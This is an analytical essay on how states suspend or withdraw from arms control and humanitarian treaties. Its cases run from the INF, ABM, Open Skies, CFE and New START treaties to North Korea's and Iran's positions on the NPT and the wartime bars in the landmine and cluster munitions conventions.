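The United States justified its withdrawal by citing Russia's breach, and its case had substantial support. The White House cited nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings. Congress had already declared in a 2018 defence law that the United States was legally entitled to suspend the treaty while Russia remained in breach, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The NATO allies accepted the accusation, and even Merkel, who called the collapse of the treaty "really bad news", said years of Russian violations had made it unavoidable.

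But China had never joined the treaty and was deploying large numbers of missiles that the treaty would have forbidden. TribLive reported that American officials worried this gave China a significant military advantage in Asia, and Trump mentioned China when he announced his plan. Russia had raised the same problem with the Bush administration more than a decade earlier and proposed bringing other countries into the treaty. In 2019, China opposed expanding the treaty.

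The two legal steps, suspension and withdrawal, help to separate the motives. If Washington had wanted only to stop observing limits that Russia ignored, suspension would have been enough, and the treaty could have resumed if Russia gave up the missile. Withdrawal was more useful for a lasting deployment in Asia, because a state that has only suspended a treaty must not obstruct its resumption. But the American offer to stay was public and specific, and if Russia had accepted it, Trump would have found it awkward to leave over China. Both motives were probably real. Russia's breach probably provided the legal grounds and allied support, while China made the administration less interested in repairing the treaty. A notice citing Chinese missiles would also have fitted the withdrawal clause, but it would have been much harder to win support for it in Europe.

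After the treaty ended, Russia said it would not deploy missiles of this class unless the United States did so first, and called on NATO countries to make the same promise, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Ends Voluntary Ban on Intermediate-Range Missile Deployments* (2025). NATO dismissed the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and on 4 August 2025 it formally ended its moratorium. The foreign ministry cited Western missiles near Russia's borders. Meduza's *Russia ends unilateral moratorium on deploying intermediate- and shorter-range missiles* (2025) traces the dispute to a 2024 American announcement of periodic deployments in Germany. The ministry also said the United States had made "significant progress" on its plans in various regions,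 according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*.

If the American account is right, the INF Treaty had already failed to stop the 9M729. Withdrawal removed the limits on every other missile the treaty covered, including American ones. In April 2024, the US Army took a launcher for missiles of INF range to the Philippines, which the treaty would have banned. It is harder to say whether Russia would have built the Oreshnik anyway, since on the American account it had already built one forbidden missile in secret.

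### The ABM Treaty, where nobody had cheated

The United States tried or considered three ways of loosening the ABM Treaty. One was to reinterpret Article V, which banned the development, testing and deployment of anti-missile systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. In October 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted a missile defence in space, argued that the ban on development and testing covered only the kinds of technology that existed when the treaty was signed in 1972. Under that reading, the United States could test lasers and other newer devices in orbit.

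*Reinterpretation* here means that a government changes its reading of a treaty to permit something it had treated as forbidden. The government doesn't have to give notice or cite extraordinary events, and it still calls itself a party in good standing. Senator Sam Nunn concluded from the record that the Senate had approved the ABM Treaty on the stricter reading. Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond that reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993. When the Senate approved the INF Treaty in 1988, it added a condition that no president could depart from the reading the executive branch and the Senate shared at the time.

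The second option was to suspend parts of the treaty. In November 2001, Delahunty's memorandum advised the White House that the president could suspend the articles that prevented missile-defence tests, with or without Russia's agreement. It distinguished suspension from amendment, which needs the Senate's consent, because a suspended article remains in the text and can take effect again. The United States had also asked Russia to join it in setting aside the whole treaty, but Russia refused (Congressional Research Service, 2002).

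President Bush chose to withdraw from the ABM Treaty, and on 13 December 2001 the United States sent notices to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints. In them, the United States said that since 1972 a number of states and other groups had acquired or sought weapons of mass destruction, that some were prepared to use them against it, and that several states were developing long-range missiles. It concluded that it had to build a defence of its national territory, which the treaty prohibited. It did not accuse anyone of a breach. Most of the "events" it cited were part of a trend of almost 30 years. The closest it came to citing a dated event was an allusion to the attacks of September 2001, in which the terrorists had used no missiles.

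This time the notice period had some effect, because the United States still could not conduct missile tests that the treaty barred, as the Associated Press reported on the day of the notice. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and two days later officials held a groundbreaking ceremony for missile silos at Fort Greely in Alaska. Preparatory work there had begun the year before, and the treaty would have allowed the site if it had been strictly for testing, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States could therefore begin some work on what became a prohibited system under the permitted purpose of testing.

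Putin's immediate reply was mild. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, Putin (2001) called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, because Russia could penetrate missile defences. He also asked for a binding agreement to cut each side to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads. In May 2002 he got a similar one, with a ceiling of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads. On 14 June Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have cut warheads to between 3,000 and 3,500. In *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, Boese (2002) called this more symbolic than substantive, because START II had never taken effect and probably never would have.

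In 2018, less than three weeks before an election, Putin presented a range of new strategic weapons as Russia's answer to the ABM withdrawal, UPI reported. That fits poorly with his assurance in 2001, though a government might reasonably worry more about a system that has grown than about one that is only planned. The withdrawal's effect on the United States is clearer. By the end of 2017 the country had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, part of a nationwide defence that the treaty had banned. Because the ABM Treaty was still working when Bush withdrew, this deployment can be attributed to the withdrawal with more confidence than anything that followed the end of the INF Treaty.

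### Who can take the United States out of a treaty?

The US Constitution requires the Senate's consent to a treaty but does not specify who can end one. In the 19th century, Congress and the president generally shared the decision. During the 20th century, presidents increasingly ended treaties alone, and this became the norm (Congressional Research Service, *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal*, 2026).

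The main court case came after President Carter decided in 1978 to end the defence treaty with Taiwan as part of his opening to China. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A trial judge ruled that Carter had needed legislative approval, but an appeals court reversed that ruling. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who was right. Four justices considered the question a political one that judges should not decide. Justice Powell also voted to dismiss, but because he thought the dispute was premature. Congress had taken no formal action against Carter, and Powell said the Court would have a duty to decide if it did. In 2002, a court dismissed a suit by House members over the ABM withdrawal because they had not shown the kind of personal injury that a plaintiff needs.

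The government's lawyers have taken different positions on the president's power to suspend treaties. Delahunty's memorandum, from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, treated that power as wholly discretionary, regardless of international law. The same office's *Status of Certain Opinions Issued in the Aftermath of the Terrorist Attacks* (2009) rejected that claim. It noted that presidents had traditionally suspended treaties when Congress, the treaty itself or international law allowed it, for example after another party's material breach, and it left open whether they could do so in other cases. Under that narrower view, the INF suspension had a sound legal basis if Russia was in breach.

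### Open Skies and the 120-day rule

Congress took the kind of action Powell had described when it legislated on the Open Skies Treaty, under which 34 countries let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory. A law passed in December 2019 required the secretaries of state and defence to notify Congress at least 120 days before the United States gave notice of withdrawal. They had to certify that leaving was in the interest of national security and that they had consulted the other parties. In April 2020, Anderson and Vaddi warned in *When Can the President Withdraw From the Open Skies Treaty?* that Trump might not feel bound by these limits.

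On 22 May 2020 the two secretaries informed Congress that the president would not wait out the notice period it had mandated, and the United States immediately gave six months' notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) argues that Congress cannot delay such a notice, because it is an act of diplomacy and the president alone speaks for the country to foreign governments. The chairmen of two House committees said the administration was breaking the law, according to a summary by the American Society of International Law.

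Waiting the 120 days might have changed the outcome. If the administration had notified Congress on 22 May and then waited, it could have given notice to the other parties no earlier than 19 September, and the withdrawal would have taken effect in March 2021. Joe Biden, who opposed leaving, became president on 20 January 2021 and could have revoked the notice. Instead, the withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020, after Biden won the election but before he took office. The European Leadership Network's *Open Skies* (2020) warned that rejoining would be complex and slow, and in May 2021 Biden's administration decided not to try, citing Russia's conduct.

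The treaty did not require extraordinary events for withdrawal, but the administration gave reasons anyway. It accused Russia of limiting flights over Kaliningrad, banning them near part of the Georgian border and refusing one over a military exercise in September 2019. *ELN Live Brief on the US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (Shah, 2020) reports that Pompeo said the United States might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. Yet the two secretaries also told Congress that the flights gave the United States no useful intelligence, while Russia gained a great deal from its own. In 1993, a Senate committee had expected only marginal direct benefits because American satellites were already better. The complaint about unequal benefits would have remained even if Russia had lifted every restriction.

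European members without comparable satellites had more to lose. Russia asked them to promise not to pass their photographs to the United States, did not get the assurances it wanted, and left in December 2021. Russia had already damaged the treaty with its restrictions, but the American withdrawal gave it a new reason to leave. The remaining parties still fly over one another, but no longer over Russia and the United States, whose forces they most wanted to watch.

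Congress went further for NATO in 2023, when it barred presidents from suspending or leaving the alliance's founding treaty without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. The law appears to be the first to prohibit a president from unilaterally withdrawing from a treaty. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) argues that such acts of Congress should count as evidence of what the constitution means. But to enforce the law in court, someone would need the right to sue, and Congress dropped a provision from an early version that would have authorised either chamber to bring a case. Other governments also have little reason to wait for an American court, because under international law a head of state can generally give valid notice of withdrawal if the treaty permits it.

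### Russia suspends the CFE Treaty

The 1990 CFE Treaty set limits on conventional weapons for each of two blocs, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The Warsaw Pact dissolved the following year, and a 1999 revision of the treaty would have given each country its own limits. Russia ratified the revision, but NATO members refused to do so until Russia removed its troops from Georgia and Moldova. In July 2007 Putin announced that Russia would suspend the original treaty, citing NATO's expansion, planned American bases in Bulgaria and Romania, and NATO members' failure to ratify the revision.

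Russia gave 150 days' notice, the period the treaty required for withdrawal, and in December 2007 it stopped supplying data and admitting inspectors. A government might defend this by arguing that the right to withdraw from a treaty includes the lesser right to suspend it. Alexander Hamilton and Henry Knox used this argument in 1793, when they advised President Washington that he could suspend America's treaties with revolutionary France because he might later be entitled to renounce them.

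Suspending a treaty can be as hard on the other parties as leaving it, or harder. A state that suspends, unlike one that leaves, may hope that the others will keep sending data and limiting their own forces. This is roughly what happened in Europe, where the NATO states protested but continued to supply Russia with data for almost four years, until November 2011. They hoped to bring Russia back, and cutting it off sooner would have made that less likely.

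Russia's supposedly temporary suspension of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe lasted almost 16 years. During that time Russia went to war with Georgia, seized Crimea and invaded the rest of Ukraine. It gave 150 days' notice of withdrawal in June 2023 and formally left on 7 November. The NATO members responded by suspending the treaty themselves. Russia's withdrawal changed very little on the ground because it had been outside the inspection system since 2007. The suspension was only part of the reason the treaty failed, since the two sides had already been deadlocked over a revised version for eight years.

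### New START, from suspension to expiry

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and required inspections and regular data exchanges. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. He accused the West of seeking Russia's strategic defeat and of helping Ukraine attack Russian nuclear bomber bases. His government also accused the United States of breaking the rules on converting launchers and bombers.

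Russia suspended its participation in the treaty with almost no notice, but said it would keep to the limits on warheads and launchers. Withdrawing would have required three months' notice and ended the whole treaty. The State Department called the suspension legally invalid, and from the spring of 2023 the United States withheld its own data and notifications as a countermeasure, which it said it would reverse if Russia complied. For the treaty's last three years, both governments said they were observing the limits, but neither could send inspectors to check.

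New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years. The two governments used it in 2021, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin had offered to keep to the central limits for another year if the United States did the same. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) recounts that Trump turned the offer down and did not try to negotiate a successor before the expiry, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of arms control that included China. Russia's suspension had already ended the exchange of information, but the limits ended only when the treaty expired without a stopgap.

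Little had changed six months later. A source told Kommersant that the two countries had no dialogue on arms control and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have started "yesterday" because they would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). In November Russia and its allies expressed regret that the old limits had lapsed (Sputnik, *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen for 80 minutes and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but by December they had not begun negotiating new limits.

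## What happens when a state leaves in order to build what the treaty forbids?

When the United States and Russia left their arms control treaties, both already had large nuclear forces. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have no nuclear weapons, so one of them could leave to build its first. Only North Korea has done so. Iran, which has been at war with the United States and Israel in 2026, has been debating whether to follow.

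### North Korea pauses its notice with a day to go

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, after Moscow promised it power reactors that never arrived. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and accounting, known as *safeguards*, to verify that members use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Its inspectors began work in North Korea only in 1992, and soon found signs that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites, which might have revealed the true amount. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice of withdrawal. It cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and accused the agency of bias.

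The notice was due to take effect on 12 June. On 1 April the United States, Britain and Russia, the treaty's depositaries, publicly questioned whether North Korea's reasons were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject. They did not claim the power to reject the notice, but they spoke up, whereas governments later stayed silent over the ABM Treaty. In May, with China abstaining, the Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider but did not threaten a penalty. On 11 June, after talks with American diplomats in New York, North Korea announced that it was suspending its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary.

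The Vienna Convention has a rule on revoking a notice of withdrawal but none on pausing one. North Korea used this gap to claim a special status, neither fully inside the treaty nor outside it. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for a US promise of fuel oil and two modern reactors. Inspectors put seals on about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs.

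### The claim that one day of notice was left

The 1994 deal broke down after American officials confronted North Korea with evidence of secret uranium enrichment. In December 2002 North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it revoked what Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, calls a ten-year "moratorium" on its withdrawal. It said its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because it had served all but one day of the notice period in 1993. It added that for the time being it would use its nuclear facilities only for peaceful purposes, such as generating electricity.

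This way of counting is hard to accept. The notice period gives other governments time to respond to the events that the departing state cites, and in 2003 North Korea cited new ones, including threats from the Bush administration. The more natural reading is that the 1993 suspension revoked the first notice and the 2003 announcement was a fresh one, which would have taken effect on 10 April. The extra three months would have mattered little in practice, because North Korea had already expelled the inspectors. But if North Korea's count were valid, any state could give notice, suspend it near the end and keep the right to leave overnight. Drafters could prevent this by stating that a suspended notice period starts again from the beginning.

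The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003. The Council discussed the case on 9 April, one day before a fresh withdrawal notice would have expired, and took no action. In *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, Christopher Ford says China kept the Council from responding until North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. Ford, a senior American arms control official until 2021, is a severe critic of China, but his account is broadly consistent with Bunn and Timerbaev's.

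After the test, the Council imposed sanctions, demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal, and ordered it to meet the obligations of NPT members. It kept adding sanctions until 2017. Ahlström, writing before the test, observed that neither North Korea nor the United States had suffered for using a supreme-interests clause, and worried that other states would find it easier to do the same. No other state has left the NPT since. But the sanctions came only after North Korea had tested a bomb, so a government considering the same route could still hope to have several years to build one before facing sanctions.

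### Is North Korea still a member?

Governments have never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT was valid. Ford describes how officials at NPT conferences kept the country's nameplate behind the chair's desk to avoid implying either that it was still a member or that it had left. The United Nations still includes North Korea in its count of 191 parties.

The legal answer depends on who may judge a withdrawal, which is disputed. If the other parties can reject a state's reasons, as Bunn and Timerbaev hold, North Korea may never have left and may have been in breach ever since. If a defective notice does not invalidate a withdrawal, as Asada argues, North Korea left in January 2003, or in April at the latest. Other governments have reasons to avoid choosing between these views. They do not want to concede that a state can escape a violation by withdrawing, but insisting that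 North Korea is still a member would not bring inspectors back. The Council's 2006 order also makes the question less urgent, because it binds North Korea under the UN Charter whether or not North Korea remains in the treaty.

### Leaving with what the treaty helped a state to acquire

Non-nuclear members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty give up nuclear weapons in exchange for a recognised right to develop peaceful nuclear energy. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a weapon. A member can therefore buy equipment, train engineers and accumulate nuclear material under inspection, then withdraw with three months' notice and use all of these to make weapons. The safeguards agreement that provides for inspections normally ends when the member leaves the treaty.

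The treaty prohibits members from manufacturing nuclear weapons, but Evans (2021), in *Going, Going, Gone?*, finds widespread though not universal support for a narrow reading of "manufacture". On this reading, a state breaks the prohibition only when it physically builds a weapon or, at the broadest, its key components. During the negotiations, the American delegation rejected a Soviet proposal to also ban "preparing to manufacture" nuclear weapons. A member can thus come close to a weapon without breaching the treaty's central promise, as long as it declares its material and lets inspectors see it.

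Iran's uranium shows how close a state can get to a bomb while still in the treaty. According to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, the IAEA puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kilograms, enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Weapons designers usually want about 90%. Most of the work of enrichment lies in the early stages, when centrifuges have to separate out a great deal of unwanted uranium-238. Measured in separative work, the standard unit of enrichment effort, uranium at 60% has already had about 99% of the enrichment it needs. A state with working centrifuges could finish the rest within a three-month notice period, though turning the uranium into a working bomb would take longer. Analysts use the term *breakout* for a move from compliance to the forbidden capability so fast that others may not be able to respond in time.

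North Korea is only partly an example of leaving with such gains, though it is often given as the standard one. It built its plutonium reactor and reprocessing plant largely by itself, and it hid its enrichment programme. It gained mostly time from membership, along with an American aid deal that it got by threatening to leave. Iran also hid important work in the early years of its nuclear programme, but it produced its uranium enriched to 60% openly, with inspectors recording the amounts.

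### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in "non-compliance" with its safeguards obligations. The next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities, and the United States later joined the bombing (Reuters, *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). In September 2025 the UN sanctions that a 2015 nuclear deal had lifted came back into force, and Iran said it would suspend cooperation with the IAEA (Davenport, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, 2025).

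A second and larger war began on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States jointly attacked Tehran and other cities. On 18 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, but the 60 days of negotiations that followed ended in August without a final agreement (Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026)). The two sides had resumed strikes about three weeks after signing the memorandum.

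On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to three (Russia, China and Niger), with eight abstentions. The board cited Iran's failure to cooperate with a long investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). FDD, a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, did not expect Russia or China to support new penalties (*IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council*, 2026).

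Eleven days later, Iranian lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to the board that sets parliament's agenda, as Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported. By late November there were several such bills. According to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, Ebrahim Azizi, chair of parliament's national security committee, said that members had registered them all and could pass one urgently once the country's leaders agreed.

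Iran's government has kept its threat to leave conditional. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said in September that the decision would depend on American behaviour. He also said Iran still followed a religious decree by its late supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, against developing atomic weapons, but that no one knew what would happen in the future. By 1 November he was saying more specifically that Iran could leave if attacks resumed (Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026)). On 23 November the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that Iran had made no decision and remained committed to its obligations as a member, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. Iran had not given notice by early December.

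Iran has made such threats before without acting on them. According to Evans, it threatened in January 2020 to leave the treaty if the remaining parties to the 2015 deal took their dispute to the Security Council. The Council has since restored its sanctions and received the board's referral, but Iran has not left. Iran may gain more from threatening to leave than from leaving, since it can repeat the threat in negotiations but can withdraw only once.

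### Is an attack on inspected sites an "extraordinary event"?

Iran's legal case is stronger than North Korea's was. Iran can cite a bombing, which is a specific event, whereas the United States cited a long trend when it left the ABM Treaty. The bombing also bears directly on the treaty's subject, because it hit nuclear facilities that were under safeguards. When Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack and called it a serious threat to the safeguards system, which it described as the foundation of the NPT. Iran can also easily argue that its supreme interests are in danger, because its capital has been bombed.

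In 2021 Evans judged Iran's grounds arguably more defensible than those of the states that had used such clauses before it. Iran could then point to renewed American sanctions and the killing of one of its generals. In October 2026 Baghaei added a fairness argument. According to Sputnik's Persian service, he said that Iran had fully honoured its obligations since 1970, yet had been attacked militarily and had its scientists assassinated.

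The claim of full compliance is the weakest part of this case, given the board's findings. But Iran may not need it, since the supreme-interests clause does not require past compliance. Ford argues that a state caught cheating is less credible when it says its interests are threatened, because it has shown itself to be dishonest. This argument works well against North Korea, whose claim rested largely on its own description of American intentions, but less well against a state that everyone agrees was attacked.

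Ford accepts that withdrawal could sometimes be justified. He imagines the collapse of American alliances, with a country such as Poland or South Korea facing an overwhelming threat of invasion, and doubts that anyone could in good conscience tell it to stay in the treaty. In support, he cites the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion as declaring the use of nuclear weapons lawful when a state's survival is at stake, but the Court said it could not decide that question. He also finds the case especially compelling for a democracy threatened by a dictatorship, a distinction that Article X does not make. When he wrote, he thought no country had yet made a serious case that its existence was in danger, but Iran could now make one.

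A more serious difficulty is explaining how withdrawal would protect the interests in question. Iran says it does not want nuclear weapons. If that is true, it does not need to be released from a promise not to build them. Iran could argue that inspections expose its facilities to attack, but it already refuses inspections at the damaged sites without leaving the treaty. Baghaei said in November that recent visits had covered only the Bushehr power station and other places fit for inspection, and that the IAEA had no procedure for inspecting damaged sites, according to Xinhua's Arabic service.

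Leaving would therefore give Iran little freedom it does not already have in practice, and it would be dangerous. By giving notice, Iran would warn two hostile nuclear-armed states that it might be about to build a bomb, and they would have three months to act before the withdrawal took effect. Evans warned that withdrawal might bring more military conflict, sanctions and isolation. Withdrawal would also strain Iran's relations with Russia and China, which defended it in September but do not support an exit, according to the Russian newspaper Izvestia. North Korea took a smaller risk in 2003 because it could already threaten Seoul with conventional, chemical and biological weapons.

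But a state can stay in the treaty and still seek the bomb. Iraq remained a member after the 1981 attack and secretly pursued nuclear weapons. Inspectors discovered this only after the 1991 Gulf War.

### How could the others make leaving harder?

Amending Article X is nearly impossible. A majority of all the parties must approve an amendment, including the five recognised nuclear powers and every party with a seat on the IAEA's board. Even then, it would bind only the states that ratified it, and a government thinking of leaving could decline to ratify. Reformers have therefore looked for ways to attach consequences to withdrawal without changing the treaty.

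Of these efforts, only Resolution 1887 got through the Security Council, which adopted it unanimously in September 2009. In it, the Council promised to address any notice of withdrawal without delay and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. The resolution also included milder versions of two proposals about exports, but Ford points out that it only "encouraged" or "urged" states to adopt them. Such a resolution would have made it more embarrassing for the Council to do nothing in 2003, but China would still have had its veto.

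**Liability for earlier violations.** France has argued that a country that breaks the treaty should still be held accountable after leaving it. This is the least radical of the proposals, since the Vienna Convention already preserves obligations that arose before a state's exit. It would have changed almost nothing in 2003, because the IAEA's board had found North Korea in breach ten years earlier and no body was willing to impose a penalty. The principle does let governments justify sanctions without proving that the withdrawal itself was unlawful. Even so, Ford reports that limiting measures to violators has not won over the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries. Its members see the NPT as an unequal bargain in which the nuclear powers have not disarmed as promised, and they object to anything that would obstruct the right to leave.

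**Return of supplied equipment.** The United States and South Korea proposed in 2008 that a departing state should return or eliminate nuclear items it had acquired as a member, and that all countries should stop nuclear cooperation with it. (Some draft AI agreements would similarly require a departing state to surrender its AI chips.) North Korea would have had little of importance to return, because its plutonium came from a reactor it had built itself. A used reactor is also too radioactive to ship home, and a supplier could not dismantle one without the owner's permission. Iran depends more on a supplier, since Russia built and fuels the Bushehr power station, but losing Bushehr would not affect Iran's stock of enriched uranium. The non-aligned states' objection is stronger against this rule than against liability, because this rule would also cover states that had never cheated.

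**Safeguards that survive withdrawal.** Germany wanted a departing state to keep using its existing nuclear material and technology only for peaceful purposes, and Luxembourg wanted them to remain under inspection as well. Under these rules, North Korea's 8,000 fuel rods would have remained subject to inspection, and extracting their plutonium for weapons would have been a clear breach whether or not the withdrawal was valid. The rules probably would not have stopped the extraction, since North Korea had expelled the inspectors while it was still bound to admit them. They would do more to restrain a government that wanted to leave lawfully and keep its trading partners. Ford counts Iran among the opponents of lasting safeguards, with Saudi Arabia and Turkey sharing its interest, because their leaders might someday want to leave too.

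**Automatic action by the Security Council.** Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea withdrew, published the most ambitious plan in 2020. He accepted that nobody could deny members the right to leave. Instead, he wanted the Council to adopt a binding resolution in advance, before anyone knew which country it would apply to. It would:

- give the IAEA wider powers of inspection in any state found to be violating its safeguards;
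- keep a departing state's enrichment and other sensitive plants under permanent safeguards;
- forbid the state to use previously safeguarded material or facilities for weapons;
- declare any notice of withdrawal a threat to international peace, which is the finding the Council needs before it can impose sanctions.

He also offered a narrower version of the last point, limited to states the IAEA had already found in violation, and asked nuclear exporters to require permanent safeguards as a condition of sale.

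Both versions would have covered North Korea in 2003. The ban on using the fuel rods for weapons would have applied from the start, more than three years before the Council issued any such order. China could not have lifted the ban alone, because that would have required a new resolution, which the United States could have vetoed. But China could still have vetoed sanctions against North Korea for ignoring the ban, unless the original resolution had already specified them.

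The obvious obstacle is that Russia and China would have to approve the plan. Ford thinks they tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons where it mainly troubles the United States and its allies, and so do not want to make withdrawal too difficult for North Korea or Iran, though this is an adversary's account of their motives. Yet both countries accepted a mechanism in the 2015 Iran deal that would automatically restore the old sanctions unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. They were evidently willing to give up their vetoes in advance for one country as part of a larger bargain. But when Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism in 2025, Russia and China refused to recognise the result.

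Ford raises a different objection, that it would be unfair to change the terms for states that joined a treaty expressly allowing withdrawal. Goldschmidt's narrower version partly answers this by exempting states that have complied, but it could still produce a strange result in Iran's case. The IAEA's finding against Iran came one day before Israel's first strikes, so the rule would now automatically treat an Iranian withdrawal notice as a threat to peace, even if Iran gave the bombing as its reason. The Council might well reach the same conclusion, but it ought to consider the bombing first.

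The parties could at least have discussed these ideas at the NPT Review Conference in April and May 2026, the regular meeting at which they assess the treaty. It ended without an agreed document, as the previous two had. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the main obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping the criticism of Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier condemnation of the attacks on its facilities. The word "never" went further than the treaty, which prohibits a member from acquiring nuclear weapons only while it remains a member.

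The conference could not agree on a sentence about North Korea either. The drafters deleted it from the final version, apparently because Russia objected. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records the South Korean delegate's regret that the text could not convey "even a simple message" on the subject. Because these conferences work by consensus, a state considering withdrawal can block measures meant to deter it. The next conference is in 2031.

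## Can a treaty forbid states to leave during a war?

Iran could lawfully give notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty during a bombing campaign, because the treaty's supreme-interests clause also applies in wartime. Several humanitarian treaties instead have a *wartime bar on withdrawal*, which keeps a withdrawal by a state at war from taking effect until the war ends. The rule attracted little attention until 2025, when five countries bordering Russia gave notice that they would leave the treaty against landmines. Ukraine could not leave because it was at war, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty.

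### The texts and their differences

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect wounded soldiers, shipwrecked sailors, prisoners of war and civilians. A state may withdraw from them on one year's notice without giving a reason. But if it gives notice while it is in a conflict, it remains bound until the parties have made peace and have released and sent home the people the Conventions protect.

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 also bars members from leaving during a war. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. Practice Source's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* quotes the withdrawal clause, Article 20, and cites the Geneva Conventions and their 1977 Protocol as parallels. The Convention on Cluster Munitions has the same bar, which was already in its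 *Presidency Text transmitted to the Plenary* (2008), the draft that went to the final negotiating session in Dublin.

| Treaty | Notice period | Reasons required | When the bar applies | When it lifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions (1949) | 1 year | None | The state is in a conflict when it gives notice | After peace and the release and return of protected people |
| Ottawa Convention (1997), Art. 20 | 6 months | Full explanation | The state is in an armed conflict when the notice period ends | End of the conflict |
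| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008), Art. 20 | 6 months | Full explanation | Same as Ottawa | End of the conflict |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017), Art. 17 | 12 months | Statement of extraordinary events | The state is party to an armed conflict when the notice period ends | When it is no longer party to one |

Whether a state must be at peace when it gives notice or when its exit takes effect can determine whether it may leave during a war. Suppose Tavia gives notice in January, while at peace, and Kellan invades in May. Under the Geneva Conventions, Tavia's exit would take effect the following January even if the war was still going on. Under the Ottawa Convention, the exit would be due in July, but Tavia would stay bound because it would be at war by then. The later treaties thus close a gap in the Geneva rule, but they also mean that an attack during the notice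 period can prevent a state from leaving even if it gave notice before the war.

Article 17 of the nuclear ban treaty lets a state withdraw if events jeopardize its supreme interests. But it also bars withdrawal while the state is involved in an armed conflict, as ICAN's *About the treaty to prohibit nuclear weapons*, a guide by the campaign behind the treaty, confirms. The combination is odd because an invasion is probably the clearest example of such an event, yet the invaded state could not withdraw until the fighting had stopped.

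None of these clauses specifies who decides whether a state is at war or when a war has ended. Ukraine is clearly at war, but the question would be harder for a country with a few hundred soldiers in a coalition abroad, or for South Korea, whose war with the North stopped in 1953 with an armistice and no peace treaty.

### Leaving while still at peace

Lithuania was the first state to leave the cluster munitions convention. Its withdrawal took effect in March 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026), and the convention now has 112 parties. Lithuania was at peace, so the convention's bar on leaving during a war did not apply.

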